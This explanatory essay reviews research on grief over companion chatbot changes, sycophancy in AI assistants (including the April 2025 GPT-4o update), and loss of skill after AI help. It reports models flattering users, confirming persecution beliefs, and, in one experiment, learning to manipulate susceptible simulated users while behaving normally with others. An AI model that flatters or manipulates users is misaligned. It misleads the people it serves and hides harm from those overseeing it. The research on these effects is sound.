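A company can change a companion chatbot overnight, which lets researchers see how people react to losing one. Boles describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than the previous model. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become someone else. Among the posts about this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

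Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is part of the definition of emotional dependence, so these posts are good evidence that some users are dependent, but they don't show how many. People who post in such forums are more enthusiastic than most users, upset users had more reason to post after an update, and some negative posts were probably ordinary complaints about a worse product. Grief alone doesn't prove dependence, since people also grieve for friends they could manage without.

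De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, and thinks it can make people more resilient. He worries that the company can hurt attached users by changing the product. A human friend can also change or leave, but a product change can affect thousands of people on the same day. The larger increase in the Replika forum followed an unannounced update, while OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. Advance notice may have made the change less upsetting, although Replika's users also had more intimate relationships to lose.

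### A man with nobody else to talk to

Suppose a man of 84 has outlived his wife and friends, can't leave his flat without help, and talks to a chatbot every evening. When the service goes down for two days, he is miserable. He is by definition emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but that doesn't mean he would be better off without it.

He has hardly anyone for a chatbot to replace, so the usual objection that chatbot companions take the place of people carries little weight in his case. The trials are weak evidence about him because they report averages for students or for adults who mostly have some company. Texting a stranger helped students more than a chatbot did, which suggests that a regular phone call from a volunteer might help him more, if one could be found to make it.

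Some research suggests that isolated people are the most at risk. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people in their lives. This could mean that confiding in a chatbot harms isolated people, or that the unhappiest of them confide more. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) reports that researchers in Singapore fear people with plenty of friends will get the benefits of AI companions while isolated people bear the risks.

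One such risk is that other people may withdraw. If the man seems content, his daughter may ring less often, and the council may send his weekly visitor to somebody else. He would then lose human company because of the chatbot, even though he never chose it over a person. He also has more to lose from an update to the chatbot than someone with friends to complain to.

Offering a visit to a man who talks to a chatbot every evening is a good way to check whether his dependence is harming him. If he turns visitors away because the chatbot is easier company, he is losing human contact because of it. If he is glad of the visit and talks to the chatbot on the other six evenings, it is filling time he would otherwise spend in silence. If nobody can visit him, taking the chatbot away would leave him with less company without making him more independent.

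## Flattery and deference in AI assistants

A chatbot can also win people over by being sycophantic, which means agreeing with them or praising them more than the facts or good advice warrant. Researchers have found sycophancy in every leading model they have tested. A strongly sycophantic chatbot can make people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. It is much less clear whether ordinary assistants make people more entrenched than they would be with no advice, or whether competition is making assistants more sycophantic.

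### Telling flattery from kindness

Suppose a woman skipped her sister's wedding over a quarrel about money, and asks an assistant whether she was right. "That must have been a painful day" is empathy, because it acknowledges her feelings without judging what she did. "I can see why your sister was hurt" is polite disagreement. "You were right to put yourself first" is sycophantic if the assistant has no good grounds for it, but it could be warranted agreement if the sister had stolen the money.

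An assistant can flatter users by contradicting them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and an assistant that replies that they did what was right for them.

Sycophancy is easy to miscount because it depends on the facts as well as the wording. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a test of three chatbots by Fanous and colleagues that classed 58% of interactions as sycophantic. That figure includes cases where the user was right and the chatbot should have agreed.

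One way to reduce this problem is to describe the same quarrel twice, once from each side. If the assistant finds the speaker blameless both times, it is responding to the speaker rather than to the quarrel. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used this test and several others on GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, under four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Validated the user | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Right answer after repeated pressure |
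|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 50% | 19% | 82% |
| None (the default) | 78% | 25% | 60% |
| Be mildly flattering | 94% | 41% | 45% |
| Be strongly flattering | 94% | 63% | 9% |

The two flattering versions validated users equally often but differed greatly on the other tests, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading. All four versions answered general knowledge questions about equally well when nobody pushed them towards a wrong answer.

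### How training on ratings produces flattery

As with the praise for the weak business plan, a preference model can learn from raters to score agreement above correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what fine-tuning then does. In their idealised version,

New chance of a reply = old chance × e^(β × score), rescaled so that the chances add up to 1

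Here β (beta) is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%, and agreement scores one point higher than correction. With β at 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 against 0.7 for correction, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. A model that had agreed once in a thousand times would still agree only about three times in a thousand with β at 1.

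The training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and the bias comes from the scores. If corrections scored higher on average, gentle training would make the model agree less, but harder training could still make it agree more. This is because the exponential weights extreme scores so heavily that a few flattering replies with very high scores could outweigh many good corrections. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in score were common and shifted the models' behaviour.

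One proposal is to penalise agreement during training just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. Sycophancy here means agreement with a false belief, so a designer would have to know which beliefs are false. Judging this is feasible in arithmetic but much harder in a quarrel between sisters.

Not every preference model has a strong bias towards pleasing people. Sharma and colleagues wrote up a test using 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into behaviour such as confirming a dubious claim or making the user's decision for them. They generated 32 replies to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting the replies that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest barely changed how common this behaviour was. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which seems to have been enough to prevent amplification but not to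 correct the problem.

Training a model directly on users' reactions can teach it to manipulate them, which is worse than flattery. In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the others, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. The experiment does not show whether any company's training has had this effect.

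### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

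The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions. It now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

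The episode fits the theory well, but it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is better evidence of a problem with testing. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, so it favoured flattery, the fault the company needed to find.

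### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. Another 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero and no percentage increase could be calculated. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

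These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice produced a reply that counted. The 87% rate may therefore overstate how readily the models endorse people, though the Reddit result is hard to dismiss.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering replies, compared with the critical ones, changed people's answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

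| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the experiments on tone and on real quarrels they were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the reply changed the effect on people's judgement. The effect therefore came from the endorsement rather than the friendliness, which supports the distinction between empathy and flattery.

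People didn't seem to notice the flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective. This may be partly because the models often flatter in neutral, academic language. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model called this "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

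The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared a chatbot that endorsed people's actions with one that disapproved of them, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. (The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) In the experiment on real quarrels, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

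### Advice from a sycophantic chatbot or none

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare a chatbot with no chatbot, though for different kinds of decision. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

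The default chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

The likely reason is that 38% of the considerations still pointed the other way, and someone deciding alone might not have thought of them. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of favourable considerations rose to 77%. The gap no longer shrank, but it didn't grow, so sycophancy made the advice less useful but not worse than no advice.

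This result may not apply to the woman who missed the wedding. The effect was similar for the moral tasks among the 30, but none of the tasks involved a participant's own grievance. People have less pride at stake when they divide three dollars than when they decide whether to apologise to a sister. Without the chatbot, she might also ask a friend who knew both sides rather than decide alone.

### Political attitudes and confidence

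An assistant that agrees with everyone could push people on both sides of politics further apart. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, some with one told to challenge them, and some with the default version. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

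Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's and increased their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The default version had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. So the first experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to flatter people can make them somewhat more extreme, but not that ordinary GPT-4o did so.

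The third experiment separated flattery from information. Some validating chatbots supplied facts that supported the person's view, and others only expressed agreement. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar for ranked-choice voting, which is less familiar to many people. Slanted information had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller one.

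Naveed and Fain found no sign that more flattering versions of an AI assistant changed people's opinions more or less often. Their 200 participants discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media, but only about 50 people used each version, so the study could easily have missed shifts as small as those Rathje and colleagues found. People's confidence fell after 14% of discussions with the version told to put accuracy first, compared with 4% for the default.

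There is better evidence that an ordinary chatbot can make people overconfident. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had people try to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers". If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, it fits the guess, so the person becomes more confident without getting closer to the rule. The chatbot can have this effect without saying anything false or complimentary. With an unmodified chatbot, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, and the results were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses.

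Agreement doesn't always divide people. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that represented one of the American parties and either disagreed with people on their own side or agreed with people on the other. As its title says, conversations that upset expectations in this way reduced polarisation. The effect of agreement may therefore depend on whom the chatbot seems to speak for. (Assistants that change minds with evidence come up in the section on assistants built for learning and reflection.)

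### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Experiments show what flattery can do, but not how often it matters in ordinary use. The 1.5 million conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, all from one week in December 2025, give some idea of this. The woman who missed the wedding could meet all three kinds of distortion that they looked for:

- *Distorted beliefs.* The assistant tells her that her sister certainly started the quarrel to humiliate her.
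- *Distorted value judgements.* She asks whether her sister is a bad person and adopts the assistant's verdict in place of her own.
- *Distorted actions.* She sends a message that the assistant wrote, cutting off contact, although she would rather have made peace.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for distorted beliefs, which does not always lead to harm. They found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, the assistant usually validated what users already believed rather than inventing facts. In some cases it replied "CONFIRMED" to users who thought that spies or relatives were persecuting them.

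Personal conversations carried more risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. These percentages include moderate cases, so they aren't comparable with the figure of one in 1,300.

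Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, though such distortion would be hard to detect in a single conversation.

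Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. But errors by the model that classified the conversations could make the rates too high. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 4,000, those errors would account for about half of the cases of distorted belief. The figures are a rough guide to scale, and even the lowest would mean 18,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million a day.

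Users' ratings were an unreliable warning of harm. Conversations with potential for distortion got above-average approval, and so did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Conversations that led to actions out of line with users' values got far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because the researchers used regret as one sign of such actions. Still, this suggests that ratings can alert a company to harm that users notice, but may reward it for harm that they don't.

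### Whether competition rewards flattery

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it encourages them to return. But competition would make assistants more and more flattering only if people wanted more flattery than they already get, and the newest measurements suggest that most don't.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones available in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But the models hadn't become more sycophantic since 2024. The estimated change was −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the experiment itself, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. They were also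 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

Naveed and Fain's results support the same conclusion. People rated neither flattering version above the default, but they were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first (3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default). Approval may therefore rise as an assistant goes from critical to fairly agreeable and then level off. This would also explain why people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattery, since the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of them.

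If so, the market may well keep sycophancy at its current level, though it won't necessarily make it worse. That isn't very reassuring, because the default GPT-5.4-mini ended up with the right answer only 60% of the time under pressure, and a simple instruction could raise this to 82%. The instruction is very easy to add, but a company that added it might lose some of its users' approval.

The lack of a trend is also less certain than it looks. Conlon and Schwardmann measured only first replies to 60 messages about economic decisions, so they could have missed changes in how assistants handle personal quarrels or long conversations. After April 2026, they also had to use a different model to rate the replies, which could hide a small trend. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but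 this may reflect changes in who gave ratings or what they talked about.

A company might be able to make an honest assistant more popular by making it kinder. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing with them or for how it did so. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, flattering replies had less of an advantage in moral trust (belief in the chatbot's integrity) when the chatbot's tone was warm. That result was only just significant, and the other ratings didn't follow the same pattern, so it gives a reason to try this approach but doesn't show that it works.

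### Someone who asks only for encouragement

Suppose that the night before her first marathon, a woman asks an assistant to tell her she can do it, and says she doesn't want advice. If she has trained properly, encouraging her isn't sycophantic, because what she wants to hear is true. The assistant could point out that she should have run more hills, but it's too late for her to do that.

If a runner asks an assistant only for encouragement before a race but mentions that her chest hurt on her last two runs, the assistant should tell her not to race until a doctor has seen her. Her request can determine the tone of the reply and which minor criticisms to leave out, but it doesn't affect whether she is safe to run.

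A harder case is a man whose café is losing money and who asks an assistant every Sunday for encouragement to keep going, saying he has had enough advice. One encouraging reply might be kind and harmless, but a year of them could contribute to him losing his house. But he may also know the figures and have decided that another year of the café is worth the money. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and would ask whether he sees his situation accurately and is acting on his own values.

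OpenAI's response to such differences is to give users more control, since no single default personality can suit 500 million people a week. A setting for encouragement would work well for the runner. The café owner might leave it on and never hear a doubt again, so the assistant should still occasionally ask whether he has looked at the accounts, and accept his answer if he has. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that he could still enjoy most of these conversations, because people's enjoyment came mainly from validation, not from one-sided facts. The assistant can admire his persistence without telling him that the café is about to recover.

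## Loss of skill and persistence after AI help

Even an honest assistant that never flatters can leave people less able to manage without it. In several experiments, people who had AI help later did worse on their own than people who had practised alone. These experiments mostly show that people learned less or tried less hard. The evidence that AI makes experienced people lose existing skills is much weaker, and the main studies have conflicting results.

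### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a student scores 50% on a test of French verbs, and a week of practice alone would raise her score to 70%. Instead, she practises for a week with an AI, gets 95% of the exercises right with its help, and then scores 60% on the test without it. The AI improved her performance during practice but halved what she learned, from 20 percentage points to 10. She hasn't lost any skill, because deskilling, the loss of an ability a person once had, would mean a score below 50%. She might also give up sooner and leave blanks for verbs that she could have worked out.

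Researchers can test whether AI improves performance by giving it to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves' results while one half has it. To test whether it reduces learning, they have to take the AI away and test everyone unaided, preferably some days later.

Deskilling is harder to show because a study needs participants who already have the skill. Researchers would measure that skill, randomly assign some participants to work with AI for months, and then test everyone without AI. To measure persistence, they can give people problems they are able to solve, let them skip any, and count the skips. A low score alone isn't enough to show low persistence, because it could mean either that people didn't know the answers or that they didn't try.

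### Fractions and reading after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some people worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning for the last three. The others had no AI. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the assistant the solution to every problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

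| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. They kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 in the group without AI. If they had excluded people from both groups at the same rate, about 141 would have remained in the AI group. If the 44 extra people got none of the final problems right, the other 141 averaged about 75%, much like the group without AI. The flaw could therefore explain the entire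 gap, though that assumption is extreme.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test, taken before anyone had AI, to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading experiment found more skipping after AI help, but it counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, so some of these were quick guesses.

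In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI.

People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison isn't randomised. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups did about equally well on the opening test, but that test had only three easy problems and may have missed differences between them. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without access. The AI is unlikely to have improved their fractions if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the others.

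Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower, and that people who rely on them never find out what they can do alone. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Some people may also just have been annoyed at losing the AI. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

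### Learning something new with help available

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, all 52 could search the web, and a random half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. They weren't significantly faster on average, although those who handed over the whole task saved some time.

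Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the assistant. People who worked in the three ways that kept them thinking about the code still learned the library, while people who delegated everything did not. The AI group had only about 26 people, or around four per pattern, so this finding is worth testing further but is not firmly established.

Two studies tracked how much help people took with logic puzzles. In both, people used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then with optional help, then alone again. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people with similar starting scores who had never asked. People who had asked less often did no worse than non-users with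 similar starting scores.

The study also randomised how many positions each request for help revealed. Participants shown three positions per request later did no worse, on average, than those who had no AI, while those shown only one did slightly worse (significant only at the 10% level). So people don't always learn less when an assistant tells them more.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the price of AI help. All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy access to help reduced learning, but the difference between cheap help and none was weak, and the groups ended up equally accurate. People who worked longer before asking for help improved more, and once the researchers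 took this into account, the number of requests didn't matter.

The chess experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* lasted much longer. More than 200 students trained for 12 weeks. All got AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help whenever they wanted. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. Asking for help hurt learning when a position was hard but within the student's ability, and made little difference when it was very easy or very hard.

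Students with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. This resembles the weak self-control behind compulsive use. They also played 24% fewer training games, so they may have learned less partly because they practised less. Every student had some AI help, so the experiment shows that students learned less when help was unlimited, but it can't show whether they would have done better with none.

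### Homework since ChatGPT

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary study. They used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders.

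In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, while in unsupervised tests they rose by 85%. For a student with an 80% chance of a correct answer (odds of 4 to 1), a 25% fall in the odds would mean a 75% chance (3 to 1). FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would be a much larger drop in the odds.

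Weaker students or a worse curriculum would have lowered results in both kinds of test, so the contrast is good evidence that students were using AI. The size of the learning loss is much less certain. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The researchers also couldn't see which students had used a chatbot.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better unaided essays.

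The students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but they spent slightly more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain something, and only 9% of those who used it did so mainly to have it do the work. A week later, their essays were no longer better than the control group's. In the maths data, by contrast, students seem to have used AI to finish sooner.

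These results are compatible if AI harms learning mainly by replacing practice. A student who asks how gene editing works still has to follow the explanation, but one who pastes in a word problem skips the exercise. The chess experiment supports this view best, because chance decided who got the button. In most of the other evidence, people chose how to use the AI. (Tutors that withhold answers, which test the idea more directly, come in the next section.)

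### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

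The study compared the same centres before and after AI was introduced, with no group of doctors who carried on without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

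After the change, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it before, although such systems usually raise detection. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, or that doctors' attention had dropped by more than the AI could make up for.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused without the AI. That would be more like a loss of persistence than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

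A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, which is smaller than the 31% fall in Poland.

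Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so an effect on attention might have appeared in Poland and worn off in Norway. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI less, since it didn't help the experienced ones. Neither study had a group that never used AI.

A three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI. But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in that study found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the system draws attention to trivial growths. If so, the AI made doctors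 worse at finding cancer while they used it, which is a different problem from deskilling. The study didn't randomise patients, though, so the two groups may have differed.

### Harm without engagement optimisation

None of these effects depends on a designer trying to keep people on a service. The colonoscopy system marks growths, the puzzle helper reveals positions, and Liu and colleagues set up their assistant to give complete answers at once. They describe today's assistants as short-sighted because designers optimise them for immediate help. The assistant that writes a good email but leaves its user relying on it fits this description.

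In the chess experiment, the help button made students play fewer games, and many said it took away their sense of achievement. A company that cared only about the number of games played might have removed the button, and its students would have learned more.

Commercial pressure could still matter indirectly. If a chatbot asks a student to try the problem first, the student can switch to one that gives the answer, and raters who judge replies immediately may also prefer the answer. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant selected for return visits or one selected only for immediate help, then later test everyone without an assistant. These studies didn't do that, so they provide no evidence that engagement optimisation causes loss of skill.

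### Tools have always replaced skills

Defenders of AI can reply that people have always let tools replace some of their skills, and have usually gained by it. Few people miss doing long division by hand, and the time they save can go into harder work. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% described using AI for work they couldn't do before, and some reported learning new skills in the process. These are self-reports. Being able to do a task with AI isn't the same as having learned to do it, but it can still be a gain.

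Deskilling has also happened with earlier tools. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Whether that matters depends on how often the system fails and what else they needed the knowledge for.

The reply is strongest when the tool is almost always available and no other skill depends on the one it replaces. It is weaker for students. An adult who uses a calculator for fractions has usually learned them already, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. The reply also doesn't answer the worry about persistence, because getting used to giving up after a few seconds could affect everything a person tries to learn, rather than a single skill such as long division.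 The evidence for such a broad effect is still thin, since the experiments measured skipping only on the kind of problem people had just done with AI.

### Satellite navigation and the doctor who checks the AI

Suppose a woman has used satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer drive across her own city without it. If her phone dies, she will probably just be late. If she drove an ambulance, the same loss of skill could lead to a death, so she would have good reason to keep practising. In either case, she can still catch many of the system's mistakes, such as directions down a flight of steps, without knowing the route herself.

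Losing skill matters more for a doctor who has to catch an AI's mistakes, because spotting a growth the AI has missed takes the same skill as finding one unaided. Suppose the AI finds 90 of every 100 growths, and the doctor can find 80% of growths, including 80% of those the AI misses. Together they find 98. If the doctor's rate falls to 60%, they find 96. They now miss four growths instead of two, but a hospital that looks only at their combined results might not notice.

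The doctor and the AI together would still find far more than the 80 that the doctor used to find alone, so taking the AI away would be a poor remedy. But the calculation assumes that the doctor keeps searching the whole screen. If she looks only where the AI has drawn a box, they find at most 90 and miss at least ten. An expert quoted by the British Science Media Centre raises this concern about relying on human overseers who have begun to put in less effort.

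Telling doctors to be careful may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. In one trial, bad advice misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works and fails. A hospital could instead test doctors regularly on recorded colonoscopies, some with AI marks in the wrong places and some with no marks. This would not make any patient's examination worse, and doctors who had started to miss growths could practise on the recordings until they could find them again.

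## AI assistants built to support learning and reflection

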